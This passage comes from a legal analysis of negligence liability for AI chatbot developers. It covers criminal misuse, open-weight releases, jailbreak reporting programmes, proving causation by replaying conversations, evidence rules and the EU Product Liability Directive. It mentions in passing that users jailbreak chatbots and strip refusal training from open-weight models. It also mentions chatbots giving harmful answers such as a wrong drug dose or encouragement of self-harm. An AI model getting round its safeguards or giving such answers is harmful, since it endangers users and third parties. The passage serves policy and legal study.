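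The developer might also argue that the criminal would have used another model if the filter had blocked the request. This argument has some support, since FAR.AI expects attackers to try several models. If it is right, blocking the request would have done less to reduce the chance of an attack. Courts should still want proof that another model would have given the same help, because otherwise every developer with weak safeguards could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

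### When the user is the wrongdoer

The developer's most natural defence is that a criminal, not the developer, attacked the hospital. An unforeseeable act by somebody else can break the chain of responsibility between a careless act and an injury. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, even a crime does not break the chain if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who ignores a broken lock cannot escape liability for a burglary simply because the burglar committed a crime.

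Two terrorism cases suggest when a manufacturer may be responsible for the misuse of its product. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center sued companies whose fertiliser products terrorists had allegedly used in the 1993 bombing, arguing that the companies could have made them less explosive. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, agreeing that the makers were not responsible for the bombers' misuse of a product that was safe for its normal use. In the litigation over the attacks of 11 September 2001, the plaintiffs argued that Boeing's cockpit doors were too weak to keep hijackers out. Judge Hellerstein refused to dismiss that claim in 2003, because Boeing should have foreseen the danger of a crash if intruders seized the cockpit.

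A safeguard against requests for help with cyberattacks is more like the cockpit door. It exists to stop people who want to do harm, so a developer cannot easily call such people unforeseeable. A terms-of-use ban on jailbreaking doesn't help the developer much either, since it shows that the developer expected users to try. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that frontier developers' own model reports treat a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

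The defence is stronger if the model contributed little. If the criminal got one textbook definition from the chatbot and planned the rest alone, the developer looks more like the fertiliser makers. Choi thinks a developer also has a better argument when someone else has retrained the model and it behaves very differently from the original.

Sometimes the user is also the victim. In its answer in *Raine*, OpenAI attributes the teenager's death partly to his misuse of ChatGPT. An adult who works hard to get past a safeguard may bear much of the blame for what follows. The misuse argument is much weaker against a suicidal 16-year-old, because self-harm safeguards exist to protect suicidal people from what they ask for.

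Even if the chain of causation is unbroken, the jury in the hospital case may assign most of the responsibility to the criminal. Some states would then reduce what the developer has to pay, and the patient is unlikely to collect much from the criminal.

### Unpatched software and altered machines

Courts have dealt with known software flaws mostly in cases about stolen data. In March 2017 the maintainers of Apache Struts, a widely used program for building websites, released a free patch for a severe flaw. Equifax, a credit-reporting company, had specific notice of the flaw but failed to install the patch on a vulnerable system. Two months later, hackers got in and took personal data on about 147 million people. In 2019 a federal judge in Georgia let consumers' negligence claims proceed, even though criminals had taken the data. Equifax settled, so no jury decided whether its delay was careless.

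Equifax used the software but did not make it. Software makers have paid for few injuries of this kind, mainly because their licences limit liability and courts are reluctant to compensate purely financial losses. Neither obstacle would much hinder a claim by the hospital patient, who agreed to no licence and suffered a physical injury.

Machines whose safety features are easy to remove offer another comparison. New York's highest court has decided several such cases:

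- In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine and a worker was hurt. The court held that the maker was not liable for the altered design, however foreseeable the alteration was.
- In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), the overhead guard on a forklift was easy to take off, and there was evidence that the maker had designed the forklift for use without it. The court left the question of a defect to a jury.
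- In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a teenager lost a hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the guard. The court held that a maker may have to warn users about such alterations even when it is not liable for the design.

A chatbot that runs on the developer's own servers is closer to the Equifax system than to the moulding machine. Jailbreaking the chatbot does not alter it, and the developer still controls it. American law is reluctant to make manufacturers recall products they have already sold, partly because finding and repairing each one is expensive. That reason is weak for a hosted model, because one update reaches every user. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by the lack of a safety update if providing the update was within its control.

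The developer still controls the chatbot after it is certified. If a certifier tested the chatbot in January and the researcher reported the jailbreak in March, the certificate is therefore little evidence of how carefully the developer acted in April. Under Ohio's bill, the developer could also lose its presumption by failing to tell the certifier about the jailbreak.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run the model on their own computer. The developer cannot patch those copies. Users can also switch off any filters that are separate from the model and cheaply remove its trained tendency to refuse. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

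A developer that publishes a model's weights should be judged on the decision to release them, since it can't patch copies it doesn't control. It knows that some users will remove the safeguards, so it should consider what the model could do without them. Publishing the weights may be reasonable if the model adds very little to what people can already do with other tools, especially since researchers and small companies benefit from access to the weights. But if the model could help a novice carry out an attack that was previously beyond them, a refusal that anyone can remove is a poor precaution.

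*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI, before releasing its gpt-oss model in August 2025, trained it to be as dangerous as its researchers could make it in biology and cybersecurity. Even then, it did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company rated below its "High" risk level for biology. A result like this is good evidence that a developer took care. If a developer tested only the published version, which is trained to refuse harmful requests, a certificate based on that test should carry little weight in a case about misuse.

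Comparison with other models becomes less reassuring as open-weight models improve. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in most of 2025. A developer can argue that its release adds little if an equally capable open model is already available, but the first developer to publish a dangerous capability cannot make that argument.

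*Robinson* would help the developer if a court treated removing the refusals as a third party's substantial alteration. The patient's lawyers would rely on *Lopez* and argue that the developer chose to distribute the model in a form that works without its safeguards. *Lopez* is the better comparison, because an open-weight developer publishes the weights so that people can modify them. Choi's point about retraining would still protect the developer if someone had added a dangerous ability that the original model lacked.

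A developer that learns of a serious jailbreak after release may still have some duties. It can warn users, stop offering the download and correct its next version. Companies that run the model for customers can add their own filters, so a patient hurt through one of those services may have a better claim against the company that ran it than against the developer.

### Whether liability discourages bug reports

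If a jailbreak report can become evidence against a developer, the developer may prefer not to receive one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect this partly explains the silence of some companies. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers required researchers to sign confidentiality agreements, and Anthropic's agreement covered even jailbreaks it had already fixed. After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks that required no such agreement.

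Outside reports are harder for a developer to avoid than internal tests, because researchers keep copies of their emails even if nobody answers them. Ignoring reports is therefore a poor legal strategy if courts treat an unread report as notice. The greater danger is that developers will scare researchers off with legal threats, or bind them to secrecy so that injured people never learn about the report. Researchers have some reason to fear legal threats, because looking for jailbreaks often breaks a developer's usage policies.

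Legislatures could require large developers to keep a public reporting channel and protect people who use it in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them and give developers a limited time to fix the problem before publication. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. The clearinghouse's dated records would help developers and injured people prove whether a developer responded promptly.

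Developers also need some assurance that a report alone will not make them liable. A court can provide this by treating the report only as proof that the developer had notice of the jailbreak, and requiring the patient to prove that a careful developer would have done more in the time available. Full immunity for anything a researcher reports would go too far, because a developer could then leave a dangerous jailbreak unfixed for years without being liable.

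## Linking the evidence to the injury and getting it into court

A plaintiff with good evidence that a developer was careless still has to show that the carelessness caused her injury, using evidence that the judge will let the jury see.

### Carelessness about a different risk

Suppose a developer ignored a test in which its chatbot gave useful help with biological weapons, and a teenager later harmed himself after months of talking to the same chatbot. Ignoring the test suggests that the developer was careless about biological misuse, but it is weak evidence of carelessness about self-harm, because those safeguards may have had their own team, tests and filters.

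In an example from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. The hunter is not liable for the broken toe because the risk that made handing her the gun careless was that she might shoot someone.

Evidence law mostly bars the teenager's lawyers from using the biology test to show that the developer is careless in general. Section 1104 of the California Evidence Code excludes a person's character for care or skill as proof of how they acted on a particular occasion, and Federal Rule of Evidence 404 has a similar effect. The lawyers need a more specific connection. They would have one if both safeguards relied on a filter that stopped working in long conversations, or if a manager had ordered staff to release the model regardless of the test results.

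### Factual cause and proximate cause

Factual cause concerns whether the injury would have happened anyway. Proximate cause concerns whether the injury came from the kind of danger that made the conduct careless. If someone hands a child a loaded shotgun and the child drops it and breaks a toe, handing over the gun is a factual cause of the broken toe but not a proximate cause, because the conduct was careless due to the risk of a shooting. A developer might also leave out a self-harm safeguard that would not have helped a particular teenager who was injured. Leaving it out is then not a factual cause of his injury, even though the injury is the kind the safeguard was meant to prevent.

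The woman with liver failure can easily show that the chatbot's answer led to her injury, because she took the dose it gave her. That is not enough. As Ramakrishnan explains, a plaintiff must show that the careless aspect of the defendant's conduct caused the harm, which here is the missing link to the drug database. Suppose the jurors think there is a 95 per cent chance that the link would have corrected the answer, a 90 per cent chance that she would then have followed it, and a 95 per cent chance that the lower dose would have spared her liver. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps happened, the chance that the link would have saved her is

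0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.81

That is easily enough under the ordinary standard of proof.

Under the Ohio General Assembly's bill, she would need clear and convincing proof of causation just to rebut the presumption. If the misconduct was hiding the dosing test, the jurors would also have to multiply by a fourth figure, the chance that a fully informed certifier would have insisted on the link. If they put that chance at 85 per cent, the combined probability falls to 69 per cent. That would win an ordinary negligence case, but it is below the figure of about 75 per cent that judges associate with clear and convincing evidence.

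Her choice of grounds therefore matters. If she argues that releasing the chatbot without the link was reckless, she avoids the question of what the certifier would have done, and her figure stays at 81 per cent. But recklessness is much harder to prove than a failure to disclose. Her case would be easiest if the certifier had ordered the link and the developer had never installed it, because she would not have to prove recklessness or guess what the certifier would have done.

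### When courts accept weaker proof

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that it will often be too hard to connect a developer's carelessness to a particular injury, because nobody can trace the cause of an answer through a model's inner workings. He sees this as a reason to prefer strict liability.

Ramakrishnan replies that courts have often accepted weaker proof of causation when the usual rule would defeat plausible claims. For example, many courts presume that a user would have followed an adequate warning. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a naval hospital's mistake led a woman to take twice the maximum dose of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Calabresi reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a court can find that the negligence caused it. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970),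 a father and son drowned unseen in a pool that had no lifeguard. The California Supreme Court made the hotel prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused their deaths.

These cases would help the woman in an ordinary negligence claim, especially if her proof of carelessness was strong. They would probably help her less in Ohio, where a judge could reasonably conclude that a legislature requiring clear and convincing proof of causation did not want courts to be lenient about it.

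### Replaying the conversation

If the developer kept the woman's conversation and the version of the model that answered her, an expert can send her messages to that version again, with and without the database link. Car accidents can't be rerun this way to produce evidence.

One replay proves very little, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. Suppose the expert runs the conversation 1,000 times each way. The chatbot gives the wrong dose 300 times without the link and 30 times with it. The chance that the link would have prevented the wrong answer she received is

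(rate without the fix − rate with the fix) ÷ rate without the fix = (30% − 3%) ÷ 30% = 90%

The formula assumes that the link never turns a good answer into a bad one. If it sometimes does, the formula gives a minimum. Courts have used similar reasoning in drug and chemical cases, where many have asked whether the exposure more than doubled the plaintiff's risk. The formula should use the rates for her own conversation, not the chatbot's 12 per cent error rate on the developer's 500 questions.

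The arithmetic can also work against plaintiffs. If the link reduced wrong answers only from 30 to 18 per cent, it would have prevented 40 per cent of these injuries. It might well have been worth its cost under the Hand formula, which would make leaving it out careless. But no individual victim could show that the link would probably have prevented her injury, so all of them would lose. Some courts avoid this result in medical cases by awarding damages for a lost chance of recovery, but they have not generally extended the idea to other kinds of negligence.

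A replay also has practical limits. Ten runs are far too few, since three wrong answers out of ten are consistent with a true rate of about 7 to 65 per cent. If the chatbot searched the web, the pages it found may have changed. The expert also needs the original system prompt, settings and any stored memories of the user. Either side can design the fix to suit its case, with the plaintiff's expert tuning it to this one conversation and the developer's expert building a poor version. A fairer test would use the database as it stood at the time, link it as the engineer had proposed, and also try the fix on other people's dosing questions.

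Long conversations are much harder to replay. The woman asked one question, but a teenager may exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot over several months. If a safeguard had changed the tenth answer, he might have written something different next, and his real messages would no longer fit the conversation. An expert can still give the safer model the real conversation up to a certain point and test how it would have replied. Another AI model could play the teenager from then on, but that would be weak evidence of what he would have done.

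### Whether the harmful answer is enough

If the developer's files contain no useful evidence, the woman may have little more than the conversation itself. The Ohio bill requires proof of what the defendant did, so the wrong dose alone could not rebut the presumption. Under a presumption that follows Thayer's theory, the wrong dose would be enough if a reasonable jury could infer carelessness from it.

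*Res ipsa loquitur* allows that kind of inference. The older version depends on whether the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury, a test that Ramakrishnan thinks does little to separate careful developers from careless ones. The newer version depends on whether accidents of this type ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent.

Whether a chatbot's wrong answer is good evidence that its developer was careless depends on how often careful developers' chatbots make the same mistake. In the earlier example, 2,000 of 10,000 developers are careless. Suppose each developer's chatbot answers the same number of dosing questions. If careful developers' chatbots get 1 per cent wrong and careless developers' chatbots get 12 per cent wrong, three-quarters of all wrong answers come from careless developers, so a wrong answer is good evidence of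 carelessness. If careful developers' chatbots get 5 per cent wrong, the share from careless developers falls to 37.5 per cent, and a wrong answer no longer shows that the developer was probably careless.

A strict certificate also weakens the inference. The strict certifier passed 7,200 careful developers and 600 careless ones. At error rates of 1 and 12 per cent respectively, the two groups produce equal numbers of wrong answers. From the wrong dose alone, jurors would therefore think a certified developer equally likely to be careful or careless, and the woman would need some other evidence.

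### A malfunction doctrine for negligence

Ramakrishnan proposes that a plaintiff should meet her burden of production on carelessness if she proves that a model plainly malfunctioned. The jury could then find for her without an expert witness or any other evidence that the developer was careless. Many states already have a similar rule in product liability, where an obvious malfunction can be enough evidence of a defect.

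Ramakrishnan suggests two ways to define a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a person might and the act would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation that users or other people have. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would meet both definitions. The chatbot's error about the acetaminophen dose would not meet the first. It might meet the second, since a user who names both her medicines can expect the chatbot to notice what is in them. But the developer would point to its warning that the chatbot makes mistakes.

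One argument for the proposal is that plaintiffs may struggle to find experts. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and some still own shares in those companies. Independent testing organisations depend on developers for access to models. A plaintiff who had all the internal documents might still have nobody to explain them to a jury.

Ramakrishnan takes seriously the objection that the rule would make negligence more like strict liability. Plaintiffs who can win without investigating a developer have less reason to investigate, and their investigations sometimes reveal dangers to the public. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person with a strong claim pay for an inquiry that benefits everyone else. The early chatbot lawsuits also suggest that plaintiffs will look for evidence of carelessness anyway, and such evidence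 may bring them punitive damages.

A more serious difficulty is that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will occasionally do something terrible even if its developer was careful. The version that only lets the jury infer carelessness is therefore easier to defend than a stronger one, which Ramakrishnan also mentions, that would make the developer prove it was careful. Under the weaker version, the developer can answer with its tests and certificate, and the jury can believe it. Courts would still have to decide whether a malfunction alone should defeat a statutory presumption of reasonable care. A legislature that created the presumption might not have wanted that.

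### Getting the developer's documents

Discovery usually gives a plaintiff her best chance of finding out what the developer knew. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand material that is relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the needs of the case. The woman's lawyers could ask for the dosing test, the engineer's proposal, the records of the release decision and the developer's correspondence with its certifier. They could also subpoena the certifier. But the lawsuit first has to survive a motion to dismiss, so her lawyers must allege enough facts to make carelessness plausible before they see any of these documents.

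Trade secrets seldom block discovery altogether. A judge can order the parties to keep them confidential, or let only the lawyers and experts see them. The model's weights are especially sensitive, so a developer could keep them on its own computers while the plaintiff's expert ran tests there. The Ohio General Assembly's bill lets certifiers remove trade secrets from their annual reports, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering a developer or certifier to produce them. If the evidence stays confidential, other injured people may never learn what the lawyers found.

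Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, but not the facts behind them. A developer cannot hide the 60 bad answers by sending them to its lawyers. A separate rule protects documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. Companies sometimes hire investigators through a law firm to gain this protection, but this does not always work. After hackers stole data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm commissioned a report on the breach. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. Routine safety evaluations of an AI model are even more clearly done for business reasons.

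Some companies have argued that a privilege should protect honest self-criticism from disclosure. The Ninth Circuit refused to apply one to routine safety reviews in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), partly because companies have other good reasons to carry them out. State statutes do protect hospitals' internal reviews of their doctors, and AI developers could ask legislatures for similar protection.

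A developer seeking a certificate will probably lose attorney–client privilege over a lawyer's report on the model's faults if it gives the report to the certifier. But if it withholds the report and the certifier never learns about the faults, it may lose the presumption. The sensible course is to give the certifier the underlying test results and keep only the legal advice private.

### Deleted logs

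A replay is impossible if nobody kept the conversation. A company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, but before then it can generally follow its normal schedule for deleting data. If the developer deleted chats after 30 days and first heard from the woman's lawyers after three months, it probably broke no rule by deleting hers. She may still have a copy in her account, which her lawyers should save immediately.

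Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have preserved but lost through a lack of reasonable care. If the records can't be replaced and their loss harms the other side, the judge may take steps to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. But the judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party deleted them to deprive the other side of them. The woman therefore couldn't get this remedy, the most useful one for her, if a developer carelessly let its logs expire after receiving a lawyer's letter.

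Courts can also order a developer to stop deleting logs. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this intruded on its users' privacy. In an injury case, a narrower order could cover one user's conversations, the model version that produced them and a sample of similar questions with names removed.

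### Experts and similar incidents

An expert who replayed the woman's conversation would have to satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702 before testifying in federal court. The rule requires enough facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. Since an amendment in December 2023, it has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. An expert would have a good chance of qualifying after planning the test in advance, running it many times and letting the other side repeat it, but not after rewording the woman's question until the chatbot failed.

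The same rule applies to the developer's experts, including anyone who testifies that a certificate shows reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu were surprised by how often courts treated technical standards mainly as a problem of evidence. The parties often argued more about whether a standard would help or mislead the jury than about whether it defined reasonable care. A witness who cannot explain how a certifier tested drug interactions may therefore add very little to the certificate.

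Evidence that the chatbot made similar mistakes with other users can help prove that the developer had notice of the problem or that the same fault caused the woman's injury. For notice, an earlier complaint only has to be similar enough to have warned the developer, so a complaint about a double dose of ibuprofen might do. For causation, courts usually require a much closer match, such as the same version of the model and the same kind of question. Complaints that arrived after her injury cannot show what the developer knew beforehand. A lack of complaints is weak evidence that the chatbot was safe, because few people with liver damage would think to report it to an AI company.

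### Fixes made after the injury

Suppose the developer linked its chatbot to the drug database two weeks after the woman went into hospital. Jurors might take this as an admission that it should have done so earlier. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 prevents her lawyers from using the later fix to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. The rule is mainly meant to avoid discouraging companies from making their products safer.

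The rule has several exceptions and limits:

- The lawyers can use the fix to prove that it was feasible, if the developer disputes that. A developer can avoid this by conceding the point.
- They can use it to contradict a witness, for example one who testifies that the chatbot was already as safe as possible.
- The rule does not cover changes made before the plaintiff's injury. If the developer had given the link to paying customers in June and the woman was hurt in July while using the free version, the jury could hear about it.
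- Several federal appeals courts have held that an investigation after an accident is not itself a fix. The developer's later test of the chatbot might therefore be admissible even if the database link was not.

California's version of the rule covers negligence but not strict liability, as the state's supreme court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974). If the chatbot counted as a product, the woman could also claim that it was defective and use the later fix to support that claim.

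The later fix could also provide the best evidence of causation, because an expert could compare the chatbot before and after it. Rule 407 does not list causation among the forbidden purposes, so a judge might allow the comparison and tell the jurors not to treat the fix as an admission. It would be safer for the expert to build the same link independently and not mention that the developer later built it too.

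### The European approach

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product and imposes strict liability for defects, so a presumption of reasonable care would not help a manufacturer. The claimant must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

Under Article 9, a claimant who shows that her claim is plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an accessible form. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm client alert, notes that this may mean compiling and classifying material as well as handing over existing documents.

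If the manufacturer does not disclose what the court ordered, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. American judges can also treat a fact as established when a party disobeys a discovery order, but they can choose a different penalty, so the European rule is more predictable for claimants. It is less clear what happens when a company deleted the evidence before anyone asked for it.

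Article 10 has two more rules that bear on chatbot cases. A court must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use caused the damage, a rule similar to Ramakrishnan's proposal. It must also presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving them because of technical or scientific complexity, but shows that they are likely. This could help someone whose conversation cannot be replayed. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

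A European court might still question whether the directive covers bad medical advice. In *Krone* (2021), a reader suffered a toxic reaction after a newspaper column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's developer would cite that case. The woman would reply that the directive now expressly covers software and that the software produced the advice she received.

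The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left out products marketed that day, until the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it to "after 8 December". A chatbot released earlier stays under the old law unless a later update changes it substantially.

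Member states also have to put the directive into national law, and many are late. According to Reed Smith, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer 2026. Twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had consulted on a draft but had not put a government bill before parliament by 4 December. Until a state acts, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but someone suing a private company cannot rely directly on the directive.

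The directive leaves the rules for negligence claims to national law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume a causal link between a developer's proven fault and its system's output, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left and the case for a new law in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that the centrist parties allied with Commission president Ursula von der Leyen disagree about bringing such rules back.
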